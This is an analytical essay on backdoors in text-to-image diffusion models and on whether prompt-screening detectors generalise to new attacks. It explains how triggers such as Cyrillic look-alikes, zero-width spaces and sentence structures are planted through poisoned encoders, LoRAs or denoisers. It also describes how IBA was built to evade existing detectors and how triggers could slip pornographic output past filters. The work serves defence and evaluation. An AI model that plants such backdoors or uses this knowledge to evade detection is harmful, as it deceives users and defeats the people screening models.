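# Do backdoor detectors for text-to-image models generalise to new prompts, attacks and data?

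## Backdoors in image generators and the detectors that screen prompts

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known model that anyone can download and alter, and researchers studying backdoors usually run their tests on version 1.4.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) introduced the first one for a text-to-image model. In its example, a prompt for boats on a lake produces that scene when typed normally, but produces the singer Rick Astley when a Latin "o" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it. The Cyrillic letter is the trigger. Astley is the target, meaning whatever the attacker wants the model to draw when the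 trigger is present. Prompts that contain a trigger are called triggered prompts, and all others are clean prompts.

An attacker could replace the joke with something more harmful, and Struppek and colleagues mention pornography, violence and images that discriminate against particular groups. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) adds that an attacker could get pornographic output past a content filter by typing an innocent-looking prompt that contains the trigger. Ordinary users are unlikely to type a Cyrillic "o" by accident, but Struppek and colleagues point to online tools that improve prompts by suggesting substitute words, and a malicious one could insert the trigger unnoticed.

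### How a prompt becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, a denoiser, and a pair of networks that compress and expand images. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("diffusion" becomes "dif" and "fusion"), adds a marker at each end, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The rest of the model receives the prompt only in this form, so an attacker who tampers with the encoder can make an untouched denoiser draw the wrong image.

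The picture starts as random noise, which a denoiser gradually removes. During training, developers add known noise ε to a real image and adjust the denoiser until it can predict that noise from the noisy image z, the step number t and the encoded prompt c. Training minimises the average of ‖ε_θ(z, t, c) − ε‖², where ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. During generation, the denoiser predicts the noise in the current image at each step and the program removes some of it, for 50 steps in much of the detection research. Training and generation both use a compressed version of the image, because that takes far less computing, and a decoder expands the final result into a full picture.

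To hold the image close to the prompt, the program makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)], with s at least 1.

A trigger is part of the prompt, so this step presumably strengthens its pull along with everything else's.

Words enter the denoiser through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each region of the unfinished image supplies a query vector, and each token supplies a key vector and a value vector. The model then computes

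M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where Q holds the queries, K the keys, and d is the length of the vectors. The product QKᵀ measures how well each region matches each token, and the softmax turns those matches into shares that add up to one for every region. Each region then receives a blend of the tokens' values in those proportions. The shares belonging to a single token, laid out over the image, form that token's cross-attention map: a grid showing how strongly each region draws on that word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the example "blonde man with glass near beach". Six words and two markers make eight maps, and there is a fresh set at every step.

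These maps can make a backdoor visible. Zhai and colleagues plotted them for their own triggers in the prompt "A dog runs across the field". When the backdoor pastes a patch into the picture, the trigger's attention is concentrated on the patch. When it turns the dog into a cat, the attention is concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog. When it changes the overall style, the attention spreads over the whole image.

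### The attacks that researchers test against

Detector research relies on a few attack families. An attack family is all the backdoors that one method produces, whatever their trigger and target. The families differ considerably in how much of the user's request the generated image still follows.

Some backdoors ignore the user's prompt altogether. Rickrolling, the method of Struppek and colleagues, can make every triggered prompt produce the scene described in a hidden prompt that the attacker chose, though a milder version only adds an attribute to the user's scene. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) goes further and returns the same picture for every triggered prompt. It uses trigger words such as "mignneko" and "anonymous", and it leaves the text encoder unchanged and puts the backdoor in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that people attach to a model to customise it. "Anonymous"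 worked well with captions of celebrity faces but badly with captions of Pokémon, where adding the word hardly changed the encoder's output, so the model could not distinguish triggered captions from clean ones.

The trigger in IBA, short for "invisible backdoor attack", is a sentence structure, so there is no odd character or word to find. In Wang and colleagues' example, "The child drew on big paper at table" is clean, and "The child at table drew on big paper", which contains the same words, is triggered. The targets they list for IBA are whole scenes, such as a cat sitting by a lake at sunset. The four researchers who wrote this detection paper also designed IBA, to get past the detectors that existed at the time.

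Other backdoors keep most of what the user asked for. BadT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, usually uses a zero-width space as its trigger, which the encoder processes but which is invisible on screen. Depending on the version, the model adds a patch to the upper left corner, swaps one object for another, or imposes a style such as oil painting. In the object version, a triggered request for a dog sitting in an upturned umbrella produces a cat sitting in one. The swap also works for words with similar meanings, and "puppy" produced a kitten even though the word had not appeared in the training data. Zhai and colleagues report success rates of 88.5% to 98.8% for patches, but only 65.8% to 73% for objects and 60.1% to 75.7% for styles. Many triggered prompts therefore yield a normal picture, and anyone testing a detector has to decide whether to count those prompts.

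EvilEdit also swaps objects, using a phrase as its trigger. In one backdoor that Wang and colleagues tested, "tq dog" gives a zebra. Personalisation attacks get a similar effect by abusing quick methods for teaching a model a new subject from a few images. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that appears most often in later comparisons.

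| Attack family | Trigger | Part of the model altered | What changes in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Look-alike character; also an emoji or a word | Text encoder | Everything, to match a hidden prompt; or one added attribute |
| VillanDiffusion | Word | LoRA add-on | Everything: one fixed picture appears |
| BadT2I | Invisible character, or the sentence "I love diffusion" | Denoiser | An added patch, a swapped object or a new style |
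| EvilEdit | Phrase, such as "tq dog" | Cross-attention layers of the denoiser | A swapped object |
| Personalisation attacks | New word or particular word pair | Depends on the personalisation method; in one version, the encoding of the trigger word | A swapped object |
| IBA | Sentence structure | Text encoder | Everything, to match a hidden prompt |

Some attacks do not fit neatly into one row. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sorts attacks by their effect on the image. It puts Rickrolling's hidden prompts under object replacement, alongside EvilEdit, because a hidden prompt can differ from the user's by a single noun. Descriptions of BadT2I also differ. Zhai and colleagues write its training objective for the denoiser alone, whereas Wang and colleagues list the whole model as altered. Two papers that report a score on "BadT2I" may therefore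 not have tested the same version of the attack.

### Who needs a detector, and what it has to work with

The typical victim downloads a model from a stranger. In the scenario Chou and colleagues describe, an attacker publishes a backdoored model on a site such as Hugging Face, and a user checks the quality of its images before adopting it. This check is almost useless for detecting a backdoor. The standard quality measure, Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a batch of generated images with real ones, and lower scores are better. Zhai and colleagues' clean model scored 12.97 and their eight backdoored models scored between 12.75 and 13.44, so some of the backdoored models scored slightly better than the clean one.

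Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, sort defences by when they act. Protecting the training process requires the training data, which someone who downloads a model does not have. Repairing a finished model requires searching an enormous space of possible triggers, and the repair may worsen the images the model produces from ordinary prompts. An input-level detector leaves the model unchanged and checks each incoming prompt for a trigger. Li and colleagues have an interest in favouring input-level detection because they propose a detector of this kind, but their argument for it seems right for someone who has only an untrusted model.

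The defender's access to the model determines what such a detector can measure. With white-box access, the defender has the model's files and can read its parameters and the values it computes during generation, including cross-attention maps. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a defender with this access who has downloaded the model, does not know whether it has a backdoor, and can inspect and patch it. With black-box access, the defender can only submit prompts and see the resulting images. A platform that offers images from another company's model has this kind of access.

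Black-box detection tends to be slow because it needs another image for each extra piece of evidence. UFID, the main black-box detector in these comparisons, generates 15 images from variations on a prompt and checks how alike they are. Wang and colleagues timed the detectors on a single graphics card. UFID took about 47 seconds per prompt, while the T2IShield detectors, which need one image, took just over 3 seconds. The same group's newer detector, DAA, took less than half a second because it uses only the first five or six of the 50 denoising steps. It can therefore stop a prompt before the image is finished, which no black-box method can do. Detectors with the same access to the model still differ in which signal they use.

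### How to score a detector

An input-level detector gives each prompt a detection score and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. In the following invented example, a higher score means more suspicion, though some detectors use the opposite scale. Four triggered prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six clean prompts score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

With the threshold at 0.45, the detector flags five prompts, of which three are triggered. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean prompts that it wrongly flags, 2 of 6, or 33%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), which comes to 67%. It is low whenever either of the two is low. All four figures change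 with the threshold:

| Threshold | Triggered prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 60% | 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same F1 but would give very different results in use. At 0.45, a third of innocent users get a false alarm, while at 0.75 none do but half the triggers go undetected.

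AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The ten prompts make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt. The triggered prompts at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all six clean ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The triggered prompt therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 83%. This figure is the same in every row of the table, including the last, where the detector catches nothing.

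Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how common triggers are. Test sets often contain equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but on a real service triggers would presumably be rare. If the detector at the 0.45 threshold screened 4,000 prompts, four of them triggered, it would still catch three of the four, but it would also raise 1,332 false alarms. Precision would fall from 60% to about 0.2%, while recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same.

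A wide gap between AUROC and F1 also appears in published results. Wang and colleagues ran FTT, the simpler of the two T2IShield detectors, on IBA with a fixed threshold and got an AUROC of 94.12% but an F1 of 0.71%. The scores usually ranked triggered prompts above clean ones, but the threshold was wrong for this attack, and nearly every triggered prompt must have gone undetected.

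## What it means for a detector to generalise

A detector gives each prompt x a score s(x; M), where M is the model that receives the prompt, and flags the prompt when the score is above a threshold τ. (FTT and DAA flag low scores instead, but negating their scores gives the same rule.) The score depends on M because the same prompt can contain a trigger for one model and not for another. "Anonymous, a photography of a man" activates one of the VillanDiffusion backdoors, but in an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion it is an ordinary request for a photo.

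A detector generalises if it still works on cases that its developers did not use to build it. To judge a claim of generalisation, readers need to know which cases the developers used, and for which part of the detector.

### What developers fit, and to what

The score's parameters are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts, such as the weights of a small neural network. Its settings are choices that people make by hand, such as which denoiser layers or denoising steps to measure, usually by trying several options and keeping the best. Developers also have to set the threshold. They can fit each of these three parts either to known attacks, using both triggered and clean prompts, or to clean prompts alone.

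| Detector | Parameters of the score | Settings | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | None | Fixed in advance | Known attacks |
| CDA | Known attacks | Known attacks | Known attacks |
| DAA | None | Known attacks | Known attacks |
| SET | Clean prompts | Known attacks | Clean prompts |

FTT and CDA are the two T2IShield detectors. FTT needs no training because it uses a fixed formula to measure how much the attention maps of a prompt's words differ. But Wang and colleagues chose its threshold, 2.5, by comparing F1 scores on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, so it still depends on knowledge of those two attacks. CDA measures finer correlations between the maps, and its classifier is trained on 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered ones from the same two attacks.

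"Training-free" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a black-box detector that lists what is visible in an image, compares the list with the prompt, and checks whether any mismatch persists when the prompt varies. The detector has no parameters of its own to train, but it does have a threshold, and it runs separate checks for swapped objects, patches and styles because the researchers already knew about those attack types.

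SET, the detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, was built using both clean and triggered prompts. It strengthens and weakens the model's attention and measures how far the output of the cross-attention layers moves. Li and colleagues train a small network on 1,000 clean prompts to turn those measurements into a point z(x). The score is the squared distance from the centre c of the clean points, s(x) = ‖z(x) − c‖², and the threshold is R², where R is a radius also learned from clean prompts. None of this requires an attack, but they chose the layers, the scaling factors (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20) and the first five denoising steps by comparing how well different options detected backdoors, which required triggered prompts. Someone can deploy SET without knowing the attack, as they claim. However, a held-out attack is one kept out of every step of building the detector, so the attacks that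 guided these choices were not held-out.

How much such choices inflate a result depends on the setting. DAA tracks the attention on the marker at the end of the prompt over a few denoising steps. Wang and colleagues tried different spans for DAA-S, the variant that also models how the tokens' maps affect one another. Starting from step 2, a span of five gave an F1 of 78.98% on the training prompts and a span of six gave 0.10%. The drop is so sudden that the longer sum probably pushed the scores past a fixed threshold, in which case developers have to choose the span and the threshold together. The strength of the coupling between maps mattered much less, with four values giving average AUROCs between 84.78% and 87.67%. Wang and colleagues kept the value with the highest AUROC. That AUROC is also their headline test result, so they appear to have chosen the value on the test prompts, but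 this raised the result by three points at most.

### What can be new at test time

The smallest change is new wording around a known trigger. For example, developers might fit a detector on captions containing a Cyrillic "o" and test it on other captions containing the same letter. A program that only searched for that letter would pass the test but miss any backdoor with a different trigger. Developers who randomly split one collection of triggered prompts into training and test sets measure only this kind of generalisation.

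Detecting a new trigger or target from a known attack family is harder, because a search for known strings fails. The main T2IShield test is at this level. Wang and colleagues fitted the detector on eight triggers and tested it on eight others with different targets, all from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. For DAA, the group made six backdoors per family, fitted the detector on four and tested it on the other two. Backdoors from one family can still be very similar. All six BadT2I backdoors use the same invisible character, and they swap objects in both directions between dog and cat, tiger and zebra, and motorbike and bike. The two held-out backdoors therefore test the detector on a new swap but never on a new trigger character.

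The phrase "target prompt" can blur the difference between new wording and a new target. Someone describing a detector may use it for the user's prompt that the detector is screening. In Rickrolling it means the hidden description that the trigger substitutes for the user's text. Struppek and colleagues train the tampered encoder by minimising the average of

d(E(y_t), Ẽ(v ⊕ t)),

where v is a user's prompt, t is the trigger, ⊕ inserts the trigger into the prompt, and y_t is the hidden description. E is the clean encoder, Ẽ is the tampered one, and d is the distance between their outputs. During training v changes constantly while y_t stays the same. In one of the Rickrolling backdoors used to test DAA, y_t is "Ducks in a river" whatever the user asks for. Struppek and colleagues call this a target prompt attack. In their milder target attribute attack, y_t is the user's own prompt with one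 word replaced.

A claim that a detector "generalises to unseen target prompts" could therefore mean that its developers tested it on new values of v, the mildest kind of novelty, or on new targets, y_t. The terms "user's prompt" and "hidden prompt" avoid this confusion.

A new source of prompts leaves the attack alone and changes what ordinary use looks like. Li and colleagues tested SET mainly on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with written descriptions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, took theirs from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people typed into an image generator. Their detector, NDDL, learns from clean prompts how generation normally proceeds and flags departures from it. Its threshold is

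τ = μ + mσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores and m is a number that the developers pick. Suppose m is 3 and the scores follow a bell curve, as the method assumes. About 0.13% of clean prompts then raise a false alarm. If prompts from another source score one standard deviation higher on average, that rises to 2.3%, or 17 times as many, although nobody has touched the model or the attack.

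New sampling settings and new base models change how the image is produced, and some of these changes are much harder to handle than others. Generating an image in 20 steps instead of 50 is a small change. Wang and colleagues made a somewhat larger change by moving a Rickrolling encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 into version 1.5 and into Realistic Vision, a heavily fine-tuned model. Switching to a diffusion transformer such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a much larger change. SET takes measurements from particular blocks of the U-Net, the older type of denoiser, and a transformer has no such blocks, so someone would have to choose new layers to measure.

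*Efficient Input-Level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai et al., 2025) reports success on both architectures with NaviT2I, a detector that tracks how each word changes the activity of the model's neurons. If a detector is refitted for each model, results like these don't show that a fitted detector transfers between models. Refitting on clean prompts seems fair, because a user can run them through any downloaded model, but refitting on triggered prompts would require knowing the trigger.

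A new attack family is usually the hardest case, because a detector's score may measure something the new attack does not change. *UFID* (2024), which introduced the image-similarity detector, reported AUROCs above 80% for every attack and dataset it covered. But EvilEdit changes only one object, so its images still vary with the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' test, UFID reached only 53.13% on EvilEdit, barely better than chance.

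This order is rough, since switching to a transformer can stop a detector from running at all. New prompt sources mainly shift the scores of clean prompts and cause false alarms, whereas new attacks mainly shift the scores of triggered prompts and cause misses. A new base model can shift both sets of scores and cause both kinds of error.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

With a new attack family, the score can also remain usable while only the threshold fails. That would explain FTT's results on IBA (an AUROC of 94.12% but an F1 of 0.71%), because Wang and colleagues kept the threshold of 2.5 from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. The invented scores below show how AUROC and F1 can diverge. As with FTT, a low score is suspicious.

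| Prompts | Scores | Flagged at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4 | 0 of 4 |
| Triggered, known attack | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 4 of 4 |
| Triggered, new attack | 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 3.0 | 0 of 4 |

On the known attack, AUROC and F1 are both 100%. The new attack also lowers the scores, but by less. Of the 16 pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt, 15 are still in the right order (the exception is 3.0 against 2.9), so the AUROC is 94%. But no triggered prompt scores below the threshold of 2.5, so the detector catches none of them and its F1 is zero. A threshold of 2.85 would have caught three of the four new triggered prompts without a false alarm, for an F1 of 86%. The data from the known attack gives no reason to choose 2.85 over 2.5, because both thresholds work equally well on it.

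The published F1 gives a good idea of how badly FTT did. When a test set has equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, as this one did,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f),

where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Since f must lie between 0 and 1, an F1 of 0.71% means that r was between about 0.4% and 0.7%. FTT caught somewhere from four to seven triggered IBA prompts in every thousand.

DAA-S had a much higher F1 than FTT on the same attack, at 66.67%, but its AUROC of 97.54% was only about three points higher. Much of the gap in F1 probably arises because Wang and colleagues chose DAA's threshold using data that included IBA prompts, while FTT's threshold predated IBA. FTT's high AUROC is also in doubt, because Li and colleagues got 40.9% when they ran FTT on IBA themselves.

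### Which of the two a defender needs

A defender needs both a score that separates triggered prompts from clean ones and a threshold that suits the attack. They can move the threshold, but no threshold will help if the score puts triggered and clean prompts in random order. AUROC is therefore a reasonable way for researchers to decide whether a score is worth developing. It is a poor guide to how much protection a user will get, because finding the best threshold for a new attack takes examples of that attack, which the defender doesn't have.

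The defender does have clean prompts, which are enough to choose a false-positive rate in advance. In the invented example, a defender who wanted no false alarms among the four clean prompts could set the threshold just below 2.9. This threshold would catch three of the four new triggered prompts, and choosing it requires no knowledge of the attack.

AUROC does not measure how many triggered prompts such a threshold will catch, because it averages recall over all false-positive rates, including ones that no service would tolerate. If a detector scores 5.9% of clean prompts as more suspicious than every triggered prompt, and the rest as less suspicious, its AUROC is 94.1%, almost exactly FTT's figure on IBA, but it catches no triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%. Recall at a false-positive rate fixed before the test would be more useful to a defender.

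Setting the threshold on clean prompts does not guarantee a good result either. SET does this, and on IBA it had an AUROC of 92.9% but an accuracy of only 64.9%, where guessing would give 50%. UFID had a similar problem on VillanDiffusion, an attack that suits it well. Wang and colleagues set its threshold using 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB and got an AUROC of 99.36% but an F1 of 65.71%. With equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, UFID must have missed about half of the triggered prompts and flagged no more than about 1% of the clean ones. The threshold was too strict, since one that flagged 5% of clean prompts would have caught at least 87% of the triggered ones.

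## Detectors fitted to known attacks

FTT, CDA and DAA come from the same research group, and all three use the model's cross-attention maps. FTT and CDA compare the maps of different words, while DAA tracks how the maps change during generation.

### T2IShield: attention maps that become alike

In a clean prompt, each word's map has its own shape, because words such as "man" and "beach" refer to different parts of the picture. Wang et al. noticed that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own, which they call the assimilation phenomenon. They argue that a trigger can only force a fixed scene into the picture by suppressing the other words' contributions. Zhai et al. object that this assumes the trigger dominates the whole image, which stealthier backdoors avoid.

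Both T2IShield detectors start by averaging each token's map over all 50 denoising steps, which leaves one map M⁽ⁱ⁾ per token. FTT, short for Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation, then computes

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖_F,

where L is the number of tokens and M̄ is the average of their maps. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F measures the size of a grid of numbers: square every number, add the squares and take the square root. F is therefore the typical distance between a token's map and the average map. If all the maps were identical it would be zero, and FTT flags any prompt that scores below 2.5.

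Wang and colleagues scored 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB and 3,000 triggered ones, made by inserting triggers into clean prompts, to see where a threshold might go. The triggered scores had two peaks, a lower one from Rickrolling and a higher one from VillanDiffusion. Under VillanDiffusion, the maps for different words take on a similar shape but still differ in strength, so many of its prompts scored about as high as clean ones.

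CDA, or Covariance Discriminant Analysis, keeps more information about how the maps differ. It has four steps:

1. Flatten each token's map into a list of numbers and compress the list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/(L−1)) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ, where sᵢ is the compressed list for token i and s̄ is the average list. Each entry records how far two of the 20 numbers rise and fall together across the prompt. The matrix is 20 by 20 however long the prompt is.
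3. Take the matrix logarithm. If C = UΣUᵀ, with the eigenvalues of C on the diagonal of Σ, then log C = U log(Σ) Uᵀ. Covariance matrices form a curved space in which ordinary straight-line distances mislead, and the logarithm flattens it.
4. Apply a linear discriminant, a classifier that finds the direction along which clean and triggered examples lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. The prompt's position along that direction decides whether CDA flags it.

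Wang and colleagues train only the last step on labelled attacks, but they also chose the number 20 by comparing F1 scores on the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks.

### How T2IShield did on new triggers

On triggers and targets absent from the training data, CDA averaged an F1 of 88.9% across the two families and FTT averaged 86.5%. FTT had 92.5% precision and 97.8% recall on Rickrolling. On VillanDiffusion, its recall was still 95.8%, but its precision fell to 66.1%.

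Wang and colleagues attribute the lower detection scores to VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts looking more like clean ones. At a fixed threshold, that should cause missed attacks, but FTT's problem was false alarms. If each test had as many clean prompts as triggered ones, these figures imply that FTT flagged about 8% of clean prompts in the Rickrolling test and about 49% in the VillanDiffusion test. The threshold was the same in both, so clean prompts must have scored lower in the second test. The VillanDiffusion backdoor is in a LoRA that the researchers trained on captions of faces, and a plausible cause is that this training also changed the attention maps of clean prompts. If so, even a threshold that suits the attack can fail because the backdoored model processes clean prompts differently.

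They also ran a small transfer test, fitting each detector on one family and testing it on the other. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, again assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

| Detector and data used to fit it | Rickrolling: recall | Rickrolling: false-positive rate | Rickrolling: F1 | VillanDiffusion: recall | VillanDiffusion: false-positive rate | VillanDiffusion: F1 |
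|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT, Rickrolling | 93.8% | 0.3% | 96.7% | 71.0% | 11% | 77.5% |
| FTT, VillanDiffusion | 98.3% | 9% | 94.7% | 98.2% | 57% | 76.9% |
| FTT, both | 97.8% | 8% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 49% | 78.0% |
| CDA, Rickrolling | 88.5% | 4% | 93.0% | 83.8% | 27% | 79.0% |
| CDA, VillanDiffusion | 67.6% | 0.8% | 79.7% | 90.0% | 30% | 81.5% |
| CDA, both | 85.8% | 3% | 90.8% | 95.0% | 23% | 86.9% |

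Wang and colleagues call the generalisation of both detectors promising, and that seems fair for FTT going by F1, which is about 77% on VillanDiffusion whether the threshold comes from Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion. But the two thresholds would give users very different protection. With the Rickrolling threshold, FTT misses 29% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts. With the VillanDiffusion threshold, it misses under 2% but flags more than half of the clean prompts. CDA has more parameters to fit and depends more on having seen the attack. After training on VillanDiffusion alone, it missed about a third of Rickrolling prompts. These are also mild tests of generalisation, because both attacks replace the whole image.

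T2IShield has a second stage that could remove some of these false alarms. It splits a flagged prompt in half, generates an image from one half, and compares it with the image from the full prompt. If the images are similar enough, it splits that half again, and so on down to a single token, which it reports as the trigger. If neither half reproduces the image, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. This search located triggers with an F1 of 86.4%, but it took about 39 seconds per prompt on a graphics card that needed 14 seconds to make one image. Wang and colleagues consider it too slow to run on every prompt. The search also requires a trigger that still works in half a prompt. A Cyrillic letter does, but the search would probably fail for IBA, because cutting a sentence in two destroys the structure that serves as the trigger.

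### DAA: how fast the end marker's attention changes

T2IShield averages the maps over time, which discards any information about when they changed. DAA uses that information and focuses on the end marker, where the encoder gathers much of the prompt's meaning.

Wang and colleagues compared 1,500 clean and 1,500 triggered prompts from Rickrolling. During generation, the end marker's map changed faster than the other tokens' maps in the clean prompts and more slowly in the triggered ones. Their intuition is that attention in a normal prompt moves from the summary to the individual words as the picture takes shape, whereas a backdoor forces a learned pattern on the model and slows this shift. They do not test this mechanism directly. The choice of token clearly matters, since DAA-I's average AUROC fell from 86.17% to 66.87% when they used the marker at the start of the prompt instead.

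DAA-I, the simpler variant, treats the maps as independent. It first measures how far the map of token i moves between step j and the next step, which the paper calls its evolve rate:

ΔI_i(j) = ‖M_i(j+1) − M_i(j)‖_F.

The score is the end marker's rate minus the average rate of the other tokens, added up over s changes from step t:

DAA-I = Σ_{j=t}^{t+s−1} [ΔI_L(j) − (1/(L−1)) Σ_{i=1}^{L−1} ΔI_i(j)],

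where token L is the end marker. A low score is suspicious. Wang and colleagues use t = 3 and s = 2 and flag a prompt at or below 0.00048, which is so close to zero that the sign of the score nearly decides the matter. (Their printed formula adds one more change, but the five denoising steps they report for DAA-I match the version here.)

As an invented example, take maps of only four regions and the one-word prompt "boat", which has three tokens (the start marker, "boat" and the end marker). Suppose the end marker's share of attention drops from 0.50 to 0.44 in all four regions between steps 3 and 4. Its map then changes by √(4 × 0.06²) = 0.12. In each region, "boat" gains 0.05 and the start marker gains 0.01, so their maps change by 0.10 and 0.02. The table shows these changes and the next ones, along with those for a triggered version of the prompt, in which the end marker's map barely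 changes.

| Prompt | Steps | End marker | Start marker | "boat" | Average of the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 to 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | +0.06 |
| Clean | 4 to 5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| Triggered | 3 to 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Triggered | 4 to 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The clean prompt scores 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 and passes. The triggered prompt scores −0.05 − 0.03 = −0.08, and DAA-I flags it.

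### DAA-S: letting the maps influence one another

The maps are not really independent, since every share that one token gains is a share that the others lose. DAA-S tries to account for this by treating the prompt as a network in which each token is a node with a state xᵢ. The states change according to a differential equation, which for a single token is

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵢ + c Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The first term pulls the token's state towards zero, because γᵢ is negative. The second pulls it towards the states of the other tokens, with a strength that depends on the weights Wᵢⱼ and an overall coupling strength c. To get the weights, DAA-S measures the Frobenius distance between each pair of maps and rescales the distances so that the most similar pair has a weight of 1 and the least similar pair has 0.

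Wang and colleagues set c to 1 and γ to −1 for every token except the end marker, whose γ is −10. A standard numerical solver computes the states over time. DAA-S then scores a prompt as DAA-I does, but uses changes in the states instead of movements of the maps. It adds up five changes from step 1 and flags a prompt if its score is 0.00150 or lower.

The rescaling makes the weights run from 0 to 1 within every prompt, even if all of the prompt's maps are nearly identical. The network therefore contains only the maps' relative similarity and loses the overall level of similarity, which FTT measures.

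Wang and colleagues also prove that the system is stable by showing that the sum of the squared states, V = Σxᵢ², always decreases (dV/dt < 0), so the states settle down. The proof assumes only that the values of γ are negative and the weights are symmetric, so it holds for both clean and triggered prompts. It guarantees that the calculation will not diverge, but only experiments can show whether DAA-S detects backdoors.

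### The test on five families

For those experiments, Wang and colleagues made 30 backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, six for each of five attack families. They used four from each family to fit DAA and two to test it. The whole collection has 6,500 triggered prompts and 6,500 clean ones.

They made the clean prompts by removing the triggers from the triggered ones, so the two groups cover the same subjects and a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic. They also discarded failed attacks, keeping only those where CLIP and BLIP, two models that compare pictures with text, both rated the image as closer to the attacker's target than to the prompt. The results therefore describe attacks that worked, and probably under-represent prompts for which a backdoor only partly succeeded.

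| Detector | Measure | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | IBA | BadT2I | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | F1 | 96.94% | 80.00% | 7.75% | 0.71% | 22.22% | 41.52% |
| FTT | AUROC | 99.98% | 88.91% | 57.06% | 94.12% | 59.86% | 79.99% |
| CDA | F1 | 97.60% | 88.02% | 1.71% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 37.47% |
| CDA | AUROC | 99.57% | 95.80% | 64.45% | 81.46% | 50.27% | 78.31% |
| UFID | F1 | 81.78% | 65.71% | 19.67% | 0.00% | 5.19% | 34.47% |
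| UFID | AUROC | 98.32% | 99.36% | 53.13% | 65.59% | 70.12% | 77.30% |
| DAA-I | F1 | 95.72% | 95.16% | 75.26% | 56.69% | 50.00% | 74.57% |
| DAA-I | AUROC | 98.14% | 99.20% | 78.07% | 95.11% | 60.35% | 86.17% |
| DAA-S | F1 | 98.96% | 96.51% | 74.82% | 66.67% | 60.47% | 79.49% |
| DAA-S | AUROC | 99.80% | 99.49% | 80.19% | 97.54% | 61.26% | 87.67% |

DAA-S's average F1 is nearly double FTT's, but the two detectors were fitted to different sets of attacks. Wang and colleagues fitted DAA's threshold on all five attack families, but left FTT and CDA fitted to Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion alone and took UFID's threshold from clean prompts. The F1 scores therefore compare DAA on familiar kinds of attack with detectors for which at least three of the five families were new.

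CDA may even have had an advantage on the two older families, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. All 12 of their triggers in this collection also appear in the T2IShield experiments, so CDA's classifier may have been trained on some of the triggers it was tested on here.

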